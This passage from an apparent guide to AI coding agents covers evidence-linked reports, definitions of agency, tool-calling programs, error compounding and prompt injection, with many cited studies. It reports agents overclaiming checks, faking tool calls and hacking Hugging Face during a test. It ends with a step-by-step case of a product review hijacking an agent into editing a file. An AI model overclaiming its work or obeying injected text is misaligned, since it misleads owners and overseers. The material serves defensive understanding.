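   Screenshot: cart-after.png
   Console: no errors

Not checked: stored orders, invoices, expired codes, phone screens
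Not run: the rest of the test suite
```

A commit is a saved version of the project, and its identifier lets the owner confirm that the evidence is for the version about to go live. The last two lines matter as much as the screenshot because, without them, the owner might assume that the agent had also checked the invoices.

The harness, rather than the agent, should attach the evidence wherever possible. If the agent types "1 passed" into its message, the owner still has to trust the agent, but the harness can copy the output directly from the transcript. It can also count the files the agent opened, which takes no judgment. A line such as "Files opened: 175 of 221" would have exposed one of Claude Opus 5's overclaims on the payments service.

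Readers can then spend their time on the claims that matter most to their decision to accept, merge or release the work. This is better than checking claims at random. The reports in the FaithDetector test contained about six settled claims on average, and if one of six claims is false, a person who checks two at random will find it only a third of the time.

Even well-chosen evidence has limits:

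- **It may not support the claim.** One agent in the SWE-chat sessions ran a code checker, kept only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean." That line shows that the checker ran, but the same line can appear alongside errors. A later check found a formatting error.
- **It may come from easier conditions.** Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally. It hung on the user's next attempt.
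- **Opening a file isn't the same as checking it.** Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to approve. In some runs, it restated the faulty step in its correct form, approved the proof and reported that it had checked every line. A log would confirm only that it had opened the file.
- **The record itself may be false.** After OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during a test, the evaluation organisation METR found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, according to Smyth and colleagues. The harness therefore needs to keep its log where the agent can't write to it.

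A list of evidence also can't reveal a rule that nobody mentioned, such as the one about gift cards. Yang and colleagues haven't tested whether evidence-linked reports help people make better decisions. A long list of links could even make a weak report look convincing to someone who doesn't open them.

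## New combinations of tools and what makes behaviour agentic

An agent can choose every tool call itself and still do much the same thing each time. Most of the repairs described so far follow the same routine of finding the code, reading it, changing it and testing it. This is a problem for a natural definition of agentic behaviour as combining tools in ways nobody scripted.

"Nobody scripted" can mean that no person fixed the order of the calls in advance or, in a stronger sense, that the combination is new. An agent that goes through the usual routine for the hundredth time is unscripted only in the weaker sense.

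### Other ways to draw the line

Anthropic's December 2024 guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which prewritten code decides when to call the model and the tools, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and chooses its tools. The guide calls both "agentic systems", so under its definitions a workflow is agentic even though it isn't an agent.

On this account, responding to feedback isn't enough to make a system an agent. In one of the guide's workflows, one model call drafts a text, another criticises it, and the cycle repeats. The system responds to feedback, but people chose the cycle. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where they are more predictable, and agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. A monthly sales summary for the shop suits a workflow, but the discount repair did not suit one because nobody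 knew there were two faults.

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on a shorter definition of a large language model (LLM) agent after collecting 211 definitions on Twitter: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The goal, which can come from a person or another model, gives the loop a stopping point. A few months earlier, Willison (2025) had praised a similar definition by Solomon Hykes, in which a model acts on its environment, receives feedback and eventually stops. Neither definition requires the agent to do anything new.

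Pocock, in *Anthropic thinks you should build agents like this*, interprets Anthropic's distinction as a gradient of autonomy. A gradient fits real products better than a sharp line, since a system's designer can settle some decisions in advance and leave others to the model. The shop's owner could require the agent to start by reproducing the complaint in a browser and finish by running every test, but let the model decide what to do in between.

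### The case for new combinations

Much of the claim's appeal comes from the number of possible chains. An agent with five tools can produce 5⁸ = 390,625 sequences of eight calls, even before counting the different arguments each call could have. A fixed workflow allows only the paths its developers wrote, so one with three yes-or-no branches has at most 2³ = 8 paths.

Most of the 390,625 sequences would be useless. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built random sequences of an airline's customer-service tools and had a model judge whether each one could plausibly solve a realistic request. 6.7% passed. If the same share held here, about 26,000 sequences would remain, still far more than anyone would write out as workflows.

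An agent can also combine its tools to do a job that none of them can do alone. Suppose the shop's owner has a new style sheet that should change only the colour of the "Apply" button, and asks whether anything else on the cart page has changed. The agent has a browser, a write tool and a shell, but no tool for comparing images.

1. It opens the old version of the page and saves a screenshot as `before.png`.
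2. It opens the new version with the same window size and the same items in the cart, and saves `after.png`.
3. It writes a short script that uses Pillow, a Python library for working with images:

```python
from PIL import Image, ImageChops

before = Image.open("before.png").convert("RGB")
after = Image.open("after.png").convert("RGB")
print(ImageChops.difference(before, after).getbbox())
```

4. It runs the script in the shell, which prints `(640, 412, 1100, 760)`. These are the left, top, right and bottom edges of the smallest rectangle that contains every change.
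5. The rectangle is 348 pixels high, but the button is only 42. The agent looks at that part of both screenshots and finds that the delivery notice below the button has moved down.

The agent gained an ability its designers hadn't supplied, which makes such cases appealing examples of agency. But the combination is new only to this harness. Web developers have compared screenshots this way for years, and the model's training data probably included many scripts that do it.

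### Why novelty makes a poor definition

Many successful chains repeat sequences that the harness has already run. Xu and colleagues describe AutoTool, which uses regularities in past tool sequences to skip the model's reasoning on predictable steps. Models also repeat themselves when they only have to write sequences down. When Keren and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna for 100 airline sequences, it produced 56 different ones, compared with 68 from a method designed for variety. A model repairing a discount code for the hundredth time runs the same loop and faces the same choices as it did the first time, so novelty can't be what makes its behaviour agentic.

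No two repairs are identical, because each involves different files and edits. But if those differences are enough to make a chain new, nearly every chain is new and the requirement excludes almost nothing.

Producing novelty also takes no skill. A program that picked tools at random would keep generating new sequences, most of them senseless. Requiring the new sequence to serve a goal rules out that program, but the definition then depends mostly on the goal rather than on novelty.

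Feedback and persistence seem to explain more of what agents achieve than new combinations of tools do. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* attributes agents' power to reasoning, choosing tools, recovering from errors and persisting towards the goal. In the shop repair, the agent succeeded because it saw at call 7 that the total was still $50.00 and carried on. It opened the console after the failed check, which is an ordinary debugging step.

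The weak version of the claim survives these objections, but it is close to what Anthropic already says about agents. Applied to six cases, the definitions come out like this, with the last column using the strong version:

| System | Anthropic | Willison | Pocock | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People fix every step, and a model writes one summary | Workflow | Not an agent | Little autonomy | Not agentic |
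| Two model calls draft and criticise in a fixed cycle | Workflow | Not an agent, as it uses no tools | Little autonomy | Not agentic |
| A model makes a routine repair, choosing each call | Agent | Agent | Much autonomy | Not agentic |
| A model builds the screenshot comparison | Agent | Agent | Much autonomy | Agentic |
| A model writes one program that calls several tools, and never sees the output | Unclear | Not an agent, as the model isn't in a loop | Some autonomy | Agentic if the combination is new |
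| A program picks tools at random | Neither | Not an agent | No model to be autonomous | Agentic |

The strong version excludes routine repairs, which make up much of what people use coding agents for, and includes the random program. That is a good reason to reject it as a definition. Novelty is more useful as a measure of how far an agent can go beyond what its designers foresaw.

The model that writes a single program is harder to classify, because it chooses the combination of tools but can't respond to anything that happens while the program runs.

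### Programs that call several tools

Suppose the shop's owner wants to know how many customers paid full price in November because SAVE10 didn't work. The harness offers two tools, `list_orders` and `get_order`, as functions that a program can call, and the model writes:

```python
count = 0
owed = 0
for order in list_orders(month="2026-11"):
    details = get_order(order["id"])
    if details["code"] == "SAVE10" and details["discount"] == 0:
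        count += 1
        owed += details["subtotal"] * 0.10
print(count, "orders,", round(owed, 2), "dollars owed")
```

The loop goes through every order, and the condition selects those that missed their discount. With 400 orders, the program makes 401 tool calls, but the model makes one request and gets back one line. If each order takes 300 tokens, requesting all 400 directly would add 120,000 tokens to the conversation.

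In effect, the model writes itself a small fixed workflow. While the program runs, its conditions determine what happens next, and the model can't step in if one order looks odd. If the model reads the output afterwards and chooses what to do next, the program is one long step in an agent's loop.

CodeAct (Wang and colleagues, 2024) had agents act by writing Python instead of structured tool calls. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this gave up to 20% higher success with 30% fewer turns on tasks that needed several tools. The gains came mostly on tasks where the model had to combine calls or make many at once. Models in 2024 wrote much worse code than current ones, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

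Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* applied the idea to MCP tools. In its example, an agent copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive to Salesforce, a customer database. If the agent calls each tool separately, the transcript passes through the model twice, once as a result and once as an argument that the model has to write out. For a two-hour meeting, this can add 50,000 tokens. If the agent writes a program that calls both tools, the transcript goes straight from one to the other, which also avoids copying errors and can keep private details out of the conversation. The agent can also save a working program and reuse it on later tasks.

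In an example from Anthropic, which is an illustration rather than a benchmark result, token use falls by 98.7%, from 150,000 to 2,000. Much of that reduction comes from loading only the tool definitions the task needs, which tool search also does, so the figure overstates what programs contribute. Red Hat's *Code execution with MCP* (2026) reports a 53% cut in token overhead on identical tasks, with a server whose only tool runs Python.

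### Accuracy and token use

*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) provides some of the best evidence, because the tools worked on simulated company data and a program checked the data's final state. Three freely downloadable models attempted 119 tasks with 42 tools. They either called the tools one at a time or searched for tools and wrote programs that used them. In one version, Rai also gave the models handwritten descriptions of what each tool returns, and the token figures for programs include those descriptions.

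| Model | Success, separate calls | Success, programs with descriptions | Success, programs without | Tokens per task, separate calls | Tokens per task, programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% | 16,779 | 5,112 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% | 74,608 | 7,553 |

With the descriptions, programs clearly improved success for Qwen and Nemotron, while Gemma's gain could be due to chance. Without the descriptions, Gemma and Nemotron did much worse with programs than with separate calls. An agent that calls `get_order` directly sees the field names before it uses them, but an agent writing a program has to get them right in advance. If the shop's field were called `promo_code` instead of `code`, the program above would crash. If the field contained "save10" in lowercase, the program would run normally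 and report that the shop owed nothing.

Shorter tool lists don't explain all of the token saving. In another pair of tests, a small model first picked a few relevant tools for each task. Agents that wrote programs with those tools used 62% to 72% fewer tokens than agents that called them separately. But Rai's 119 tasks come from only 21 templates, and the models ran without extended reasoning, so these effects may be larger or smaller in leading models.

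Patel and colleagues tested 14 commercial models on 309 tasks from BFCL v4, a standard benchmark for tool calling. Eleven did at least as well with programs as with separate calls, and their average score rose from 78.0% to 82.3%. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini scored 20 to 27 points lower with programs, because they tended to write the characters `\n` where a program needed a real line break. These three drops pulled the average for programs across all 14 models slightly below the average for separate calls.

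The benchmark is a weak test of whether models can combine tools, because its tools are dummies that return only the arguments they receive. In one task, the model has to find a circle's circumference with one tool and pass it to another. Patel and colleagues print a program that calls the first tool, discards its output and calculates the circumference itself.

The same experiments suggest that writing a program starts saving tokens at roughly 26 calls, because the instructions for writing programs take up tokens on every task. At 48 calls, separate calls used 5,097 tokens and a program used 3,535. The break-even point should come at fewer calls with real tools, which often return far more text than the dummy tools used here. Claude Sonnet 5 also started leaving out calls when it had to request more than 70 at once, but it could make 100 calls from a program without trouble. GPT-5.6 Sol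 could request all 100 separately.

Programs add less to ordinary coding work, where agents already have a shell that can run them. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex their usual tools, a set without file-editing tools, or only a tool for running code. Success rates differed by no more than three points. The code-only set cost 24.6% less than the cheaper of the other two for Claude Code on calculation tasks, and 19.9% less for Codex on SWE-bench repairs. It cost 14.4% more for Claude Code on SWE-bench, mostly because of failed runs, although this difference could be chance.

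### What programs cost in debugging and safety

*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared separate tool calls with programs on tasks that used ten MCP servers. Separate calls often took dozens of turns, while programs usually took one and did about as well. On some tasks that involved three servers, programs did worse, typically because the model had left out a condition. An agent that works step by step can notice the problem and adjust its next call, but an agent that has built a wrong assumption into a program has to rewrite the whole program.

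Felendler and colleagues therefore favour separate tool calls for open-ended work, such as deciding which search results are relevant, and programs for predictable operations, such as calculations. Repeating the same browser check on many inputs is predictable, which may be why Claude Opus 4.7 mostly chose scripts in CATTest.

Running a corrected program again is risky when the first version has already changed something. Suppose the shop's program finds 37 affected orders and starts issuing refunds, but crashes after 20. If the agent fixes the bug and starts from the beginning, 20 customers will get two refunds. A safer approach would be to have one program list the refunds for the owner to approve, and a second program issue them, recording each payment and skipping any order it has already paid.

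As with a shell command, the harness may receive only one request to run code instead of 37 requests for refunds, so permission limits must also cover the tools the program calls. Anthropic warns that running a model's code requires a sandbox, resource limits and monitoring, which add work that direct tool calls avoid. Felendler and colleagues found that a sandbox isn't enough, because a program can do harm with the tools it is allowed to use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) shows that unscripted chains of any kind can go beyond what people intended.

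### Unseen tools and unseen combinations

An agent that can combine tools in new ways should be able to handle both tools and combinations that it never saw in training. These are separate abilities. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) explains that with an unfamiliar tool, a model has to rely on the documentation instead of remembered calls. *CompoWorld* (2026) describes unfamiliar combinations, where the model already knows the tools but has to use them in a new structure and make sure each step gets what it needs from the others.

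Models can handle some unfamiliar tools. According to *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, ToolLLM was trained on one set of programming interfaces and did well on a benchmark with an entirely different set. *Toolcompass* (2026) presents a training method that groups tools by function, so that experience with one tool helps the model use similar tools it hasn't seen, and reports consistent improvements. This ability is useful when a company replaces one weather service with another, but the agent may still be following a familiar sequence of steps.

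Combinations seem to be harder than their separate parts. *CompoWorld* cites CompWoB, a benchmark that joins simple web tasks into longer ones, where success on the separate tasks didn't reliably carry over. Some drop in success would be inevitable even if combining tasks added no difficulty, because a longer task has more steps that can fail.

Many benchmarks can't measure this ability. *SkillCraft* (2026) argues that if a few basic calls are enough to solve a task, an agent has little reason to build anything more complex. To address this, Keren and colleagues first generated a wide variety of plausible tool sequences, then wrote a customer-service task around each. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 72% to 94% of the original benchmark's tasks, depending on the setting, but only 34% to 61% of the new ones.

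The unfamiliar combinations may have contributed little to the drop in success, because Keren and colleagues also made the simulated customers vaguer and less cooperative, and added misleading records, such as a fully booked flight on the right route. In a separate test on airline and retail tasks, these obstacles alone lowered success by 36% to 55%, about as much as Gemini 3 Flash's whole drop on those two kinds of task, which was 32% to 53%. The comparison is inconclusive, because the tasks without obstacles had unusually explicit instructions, which would have made any new combination easier to follow.

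Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, came closer to separating reasoning from memory. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions about places and calculations until it almost always succeeded. They then tested it with several changes, including these:

- They replaced a tool's name with a meaningless label, such as `Tool_2A3D`.
- They kept a familiar name but changed the description to forbid using the tool.
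- They added one tool that could do the work of several.
- They reversed a dependency, so that a tool the model used to call first now needed another tool's output.

A model that works from the descriptions should cope with all four, while one that has memorised chains would probably call the forbidden tool, ignore the shortcut and keep to the old order. Lv and colleagues trained one version of a model on worked examples and another with reinforcement learning, and both got worse when the tools or their results changed. The first depended heavily on familiar names and sequences. The second made better use of the descriptions but was poor at recognising tasks it couldn't do.

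These results show that training can produce memorised chains that look like skill until something changes. They are weak evidence about leading models, which are much larger and learn from far more varied tasks. Outsiders also can't tell which combinations those models saw in training, so a fair test would need invented tools. It would pair tasks of the same length, wording and difficulty, one with a familiar order of steps and one with an unfamiliar order. For example, in an invented shop system, one task could require an order number to get a refund code, and the other could require a refund code to get an order number.

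## How errors spread through a long chain

Every extra step gives an agent another chance to go wrong. Suppose a task takes *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins the result. The chain then succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. With 40 steps at 98% each, the chain succeeds about 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰).

In this model, checking makes the chain much more reliable. If checks catch 80% of errors and repairs fix 90% of those, together they remove 72% of all errors. The error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.56%, so the whole chain succeeds about 80% of the time.

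Small gains in *p* matter most when *p* is already high. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the longest chain a model can finish with success rate *s* as

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

A model has a 50% chance of completing a chain of about 34 steps if its accuracy on each step is 98%, 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A model can therefore start completing much longer tasks while its accuracy on single steps hardly seems to improve.

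False alarms reduce the benefit of checking. If the checks also flag 5% of correct steps, and one needless repair in ten breaks something, needless repairs add about 4.9 errors per 1,000 steps to the 5.6 that survive the checks. The chain then succeeds 66% of the time instead of 80%.

### Why steps aren't independent

Many errors are harmless in practice, although the simple model treats every error as fatal and every step as independent of the steps before it. A search with a misspelt word may waste only one call, while a wrong belief about how the shop stores its prices can spoil every later step.

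*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs, most of which had a label for every step. A step counted as wrong only if it changed something, was a mistake given the evidence available at the time, and led away from a solution.

| | Software engineering | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
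| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Task solved despite a mistake | 72% | 19% |

Errors therefore come in clusters. The software figures imply that about 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, 14% of 40-step runs would contain none, but with clustering about 30% do. For the same average error rate, clustering leaves more runs free of errors and puts more errors in the runs that have any.

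Some of the clustering probably reflects differences between runs, not one error causing another. A weak model or a hard task makes an error more likely at one step and also at the next.

The large difference in recovery seems to come from feedback. In the software runs, agents overlooked their mistakes 76% of the time, but a failing test or an error message often exposed the problem anyway. In the terminal tasks, agents usually noticed something was wrong but had less feedback to help them fix it.

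### Errors in the history

Experiments that change an agent's history give better evidence about cause. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first turn, but more than half of its runs contained an error within 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% on every turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns.

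The researchers then changed the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers were wrong. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more often the model was wrong at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models performed better in long conversations, but they still made more errors when the history contained wrong answers. A plausible explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it began, including its mistakes.

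Earlier mistakes didn't make Qwen3 models more likely to err when they reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. A coding agent can't ignore its earlier mistakes as easily, because its edits are still in the files.

Deleting errors from an agent's history can make its later work worse. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026), using tasks in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan. At 319 points where the agent had saved a wrong value, they stopped the run, edited the history, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They left the wrong value in the grid each time. The score is the share of the next two or three unfinished squares that ended up right.

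| History given to the next model | Squares right |
|---|---|
| The original error | 50% |
| The error, plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| The error, plus a note that identified it and gave the right value | 66% |
| A false record that the agent had saved the right value | 44% |

The false record may have led the model to skip a square that looked finished. But most of the loss came from other squares, and Pakhomov and colleagues can't explain why. The note that corrected the error helped, but it would be hard to provide in practice because a harness rarely has the right answer. A note that only flagged the error had no clear effect.

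A second experiment, which used simulated everyday apps with a database, varied whether a change had taken effect and whether the history reported success. When the change had not taken effect, a false report of success cut task completion from 45% to 28%. When it had, a false report of failure cut completion from 49% to 38%. If the change in that second case had added a record, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again about half the time, which in a shop could mean issuing a second refund.

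### Success by task length

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a curve to each model's results and reads off the length at which the model succeeds half the time. Rearranging the formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as

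1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls.

According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR estimated that GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.8. The last column shows what a constant failure rate per minute would predict from the same 50% horizon.

| Task length | METR's curve | Constant failure rate |
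|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 2 h 17 min | 50% | 50% |
| 4 h 34 min | 36% | 25% |
| 9 h 8 min | 24% | 6% |

GPT-5 does worse than the simple model predicts on short tasks and better on long ones. Variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length would explain this, since some short tasks are too hard for GPT-5 and some long ones are easy for it. Recovery from errors would also help on long tasks. The comparison is rough because METR chose the shape of the curve and corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026, after publishing these figures.

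The time a task takes a human is also an imperfect measure of how many steps it involves. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

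Newer models can handle much longer tasks, but METR's estimates of how long are less precise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that needed judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Work that needs judgment has no quick test that would catch an error early.

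The latest models still do worse on longer chains. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D worlds in which one event mechanically causes the next. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. The same model's score fell least when it ran in Codex, so the harness can affect the size of the drop.

### How the patterns look in a transcript

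| Pattern | What the transcript shows |
|---|---|
| Wrong early assumption | A belief that no tool result supports, then edits and tests that rely on it |
| Misread error message | A next call that doesn't address the stated cause |
| Repeated calls | The same tool and arguments, with no change in between and no new information |
| Lost details | Another read of a file the agent has already seen, or a value that contradicts an earlier result |
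| Early stopping | A final message while parts of the task are still open |

A wrong assumption is the hardest error to spot because later work can be consistent with it. Suppose the agent assumes the shop stores prices in dollars, when it stores them in cents. The agent adds free shipping for orders of 50 or more and writes a test with a price of 60, which passes. Every order of 50 cents or more now ships free. A misplaced edit or an outdated browser page can mislead an agent in the same way.

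*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that respond to such trouble with local patches instead of going back to check the assumption. Rahman and colleagues found that invalid commands and repeated actions mostly resulted from earlier mistakes, while 69% of reasoning faults were new errors. The cause of a failure may therefore come before the first error message in the transcript. The final step often doesn't help locate it, because 84.1% of failed runs ended on a step that looked correct.

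Finding the original mistake is hard for models too. The best of six leading models located it in only 26.8% of the software runs and 32.3% of the terminal runs. The models were also systematically biased in judging whether a run had failed, and some flagged correct runs as failures.

#### Repeated calls in SciAgentGym

*SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 259 tasks with 1,780 scientific tools. Each task had several questions and counted as solved only if every answer was right. The small Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.55 calls per task and solved 23.4% of the tasks, while GPT-5 averaged 3.41 calls and solved 41.3%. The weaker models often called similar tools again without learning anything.

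The number of tool calls alone is a poor warning sign of failure. Its correlation with success was only −0.18, so it explains about 3% of the variation in success. A difficult task may need many useful calls.

Across 6,617 errors, the median model responded to the error message only 32.9% of the time, corrected the faulty arguments 6.6% of the time and successfully changed its approach 15.3% of the time. If a tool reports a missing argument and the agent sends the same request again, it will get the same error.

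Success also fell as tasks got longer, as it did with the number of tools in TRAJECT-Bench. GPT-5 solved 58.8% of tasks with up to three steps and 34.6% of those with eight or more. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 57.4% to 20.3%. If the short tasks took three steps and the long ones eight, a constant error rate per step would have reduced both models' success to about 23–24% on the long tasks, so GPT-5 did better than a constant rate predicts.

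Training can help models recover from errors. Shen and colleagues raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 23.4% to 30.1% by training it on recorded tool use. Training without examples of failed calls and their corrections raised the score to 26.6%, nearly half of the full gain, although the researchers call these examples essential.

All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably repeat themselves less. A harness can still easily guard against loops by warning the agent when it repeats an identical call and nothing has changed since the last one. It shouldn't block repeated calls, because rerunning a test after an edit is good practice, and a page may need a moment to load.

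#### Lost details and early stopping

Albayaydh and colleagues describe research on long coding conversations in which agents reread files, repeated failed calls and wrote redundant summaries. Each repetition takes up more of the context window, which can make the problem worse.

Anthropic found that some models also start to wrap up as they approach what they treat as their context limit, a behaviour it calls "context anxiety". In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tendency was so strong that compaction didn't solve it, so Anthropic instead started a new agent with an empty context and written notes from the old one. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behaviour was gone in Claude Opus 4.5, which made the restarts unnecessary. Developers should therefore remove such workarounds from a harness once a newer model no longer needs them.

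### ChainSWE: one bug after another

Most coding benchmarks reset the project before each bug, but a real project keeps the agent's earlier edits. Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *CHAINSWE*, built 100 chains of related bugs from 54 Python projects, almost all with three bugs each. Agents started each bug either from the correct earlier fixes or from their own earlier edits. In a third version, they also kept the earlier conversation. These are the shares of bugs that GPT-5.5 fixed:

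| Starting point | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct earlier fixes | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| The agent's own edits | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| Own edits and earlier conversation | 61.9% | 44.7% | 37.8% |

Across seven models, the share of bugs fixed fell from 58.9% to 36.5% when agents built on their own edits. GPT-5.5 did better on the later bugs when it started from correct code, so those bugs weren't harder in themselves. Keeping the conversation history helped GPT-5.5 but made almost no difference on average.

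The share of chains in which an agent fixed every bug fell much less, from 20.0% to 17.0%. If fixes that passed their tests often left hidden damage, this share should have fallen further. Most of the later failures therefore seem to follow a bug the agent had already failed to fix, so it makes sense to finish one repair before starting the next.

Jin and colleagues also examined 663 failures on later bugs. In 318 of them (48%), the agent could fix the bug when it started from correct code. When they could trace the cause to one file, an earlier edit had usually done too little. Edits that had done too much accounted for about a tenth of these cases. In one project, the original developers had changed five files, but the agent changed only the two that the bug report named, and a later test depended on the other changes.

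It seems harsh to count all of these failures as errors. A bug report may contain no hint of the wider restructuring the developers did at the same time, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later tests depend on requirements an agent couldn't have known. The 48% also includes some failures due to chance, since an agent may fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next.

### Recovering from errors

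Agents often recover from errors without help. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found in *When to Intervene?* that agents resolved 725 of 1,403 errors by themselves, often within a few steps. The rate was 55% on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks. Rahman and colleagues report a lower figure, 30.5%, but they counted a recovery only if the agent went on to solve the whole task. When an error is easy to undo, it makes sense to give the agent a few steps to fix it before intervening.

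Asking the agent to think again is less reliable than giving it outside feedback. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that models don't reliably improve their reasoning without such feedback and sometimes make it worse. A failed test or a wrong total on the page shows the agent a specific problem to fix.

Checkpoints limit how much work an error can spoil. Take the 40-step task again, with 98% accuracy per step, and allow one retry.

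| Method | Chance of success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | 45% | 40 |
| Retry the whole task | 69% | 62 |
| Check every ten steps and retry only the failed part | 87% | 47 |

These figures apply only if each check is perfect and each retry is independent. A retry based on the same wrong assumption will probably fail again, so the agent should work out what it got wrong before retrying.

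For a coding agent, a practical routine is:

1. Make one small change that a test or browser check can confirm.
2. If the check passes, save the version with a Git commit that names the check.
3. If it fails, try a repair. After two failed repairs, return to the last good commit.
4. Record what the failed attempt revealed before trying something else.

Git restores only the files it tracks. It can't take back an email or a refund, and it doesn't restore the shop's database, which needs its own backup.

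The agent also needs to know when its files have been returned to an earlier commit, because the transcript still contains success messages for the later edits. These messages resemble the false reports of success that lowered task completion in the database experiment. The harness should add a plain note, such as "The edits in calls 14 to 19 no longer exist. The files match commit 4f2c1a9."

If the conversation has become long or confused, a new agent can take over from written notes:

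```
Goal: SAVE10 takes 10% off everything except gift cards
Last good version: commit 4f2c1a9 (cart total correct, tests pass)
Undone: edits to src/invoice.js, which broke the PDF invoice
Learned: the shop stores prices in cents
Next: find where the invoice page calculates its total
```

A summary of earlier work can omit details that matter later. In ChainSWE, the share of bugs fixed fell by 33% when repairs built on earlier edits and the harness kept the full history of the current repair. It fell by 40% when the harness summarised older messages instead. Anthropic's Managed Agents keeps a complete log outside the context window, so the harness can retrieve details that a summary left out. If the harness crashes, a new one can read the log and continue from the last recorded event.

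### Reliability over repeated runs

If an agent succeeds in 80% of runs, the chance that it succeeds in all of five independent runs is only 33% (0.8⁵), while the chance that it succeeds at least once is 99.97%. The same agent can therefore look unreliable or excellent depending on which figure a developer reports. To have an 80% chance of succeeding five times in a row, an agent must succeed in 95.6% of runs.

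This calculation assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent. If the agent always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, it will succeed five times out of five on 80% of all tasks. For an average success rate of 80%, the share of tasks on which it succeeds all five times can be anywhere between 33% and 80%.

An average success rate doesn't show how often agents succeed on every attempt at a task. Rahman and colleagues used five agent runs on each of 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, and the average success rate was 81.8%. Scout, a small model they had trained to find mistakes, then chose the most promising run for each task. This raised success to 90.2%, so at least that share of the tasks had a successful run. Given these two figures, the agents could have succeeded all five times on as few as 9% of the tasks or as many as 80%.

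Albayaydh and colleagues cite 2026 research that found recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Anyone who plans to leave an agent unsupervised on a routine job should therefore first run the job many times from the same starting state. Even ten successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%.

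## Hostile pages and damaging tool calls

An agent can avoid every error described so far and still do harm, because strangers may have written some of the text it works from. Web pages, emails and downloaded files all enter the prompt as tool results. OpenAI describes prompt injection as an attack in which someone hides instructions in such content so that the agent follows the attacker's wishes instead of the user's. The attacker doesn't need to choose a victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of a single email, sent to a thousand inboxes, that can hijack any agent that summarises it.

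### From a product review to a file edit

Suppose the shop's owner asks the agent to make customer reviews easier to read. One reviewer has ended a review by telling AI agents to change the shop's heading to "Hello".

1. The agent opens a product page. The browser tool returns the page's text, including the review.
2. The harness adds this result to the prompt, which already contains the owner's request. The model now has two instructions in front of it, and only one is from the owner.
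3. The model mistakes the reviewer's sentence for part of the task and searches for the file that contains the heading.
4. It requests an edit to `header.html`. The file is inside the project and the agent has read it, so the harness makes the change.
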